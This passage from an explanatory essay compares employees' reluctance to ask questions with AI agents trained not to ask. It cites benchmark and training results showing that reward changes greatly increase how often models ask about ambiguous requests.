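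Embarrassment and lost points affect behavior at different times, though. A new employee expects embarrassment when deciding whether to ask, so a friendly manager can reduce it on the spot. An agent working for a manager doesn't expect to lose a point, but training has already shaped its habits, so telling it that questions are welcome works only as an instruction. Instructions can still help a lot. Codex solved far more HiL-Bench tasks after researchers told it that it must ask.

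Scoring is also easier to change than people's reluctance to ask. With about 22 hours of training, adding the reward for when to ask raised the share of ambiguous requests that Li and colleagues' model asked about from 17.1% to 87.3%. Trainee doctors in the UK, by contrast, were just as likely to hesitate to call a senior in 2026 as in 2025. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the difference, and it is unfair to hospitals because a simulated user, unlike a senior doctor, never gets tired or irritable.

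Rewriting a reward still takes work. Li and colleagues needed people to label which requests were ambiguous, and Trinh and colleagues needed experts to plant the gaps. A firm that merely uses an agent usually can't retrain it, so it depends on the developer to design the reward well. A badly chosen reward also has wider effects than an irritable surgeon who discourages the residents on one ward, because it affects every copy of the model.
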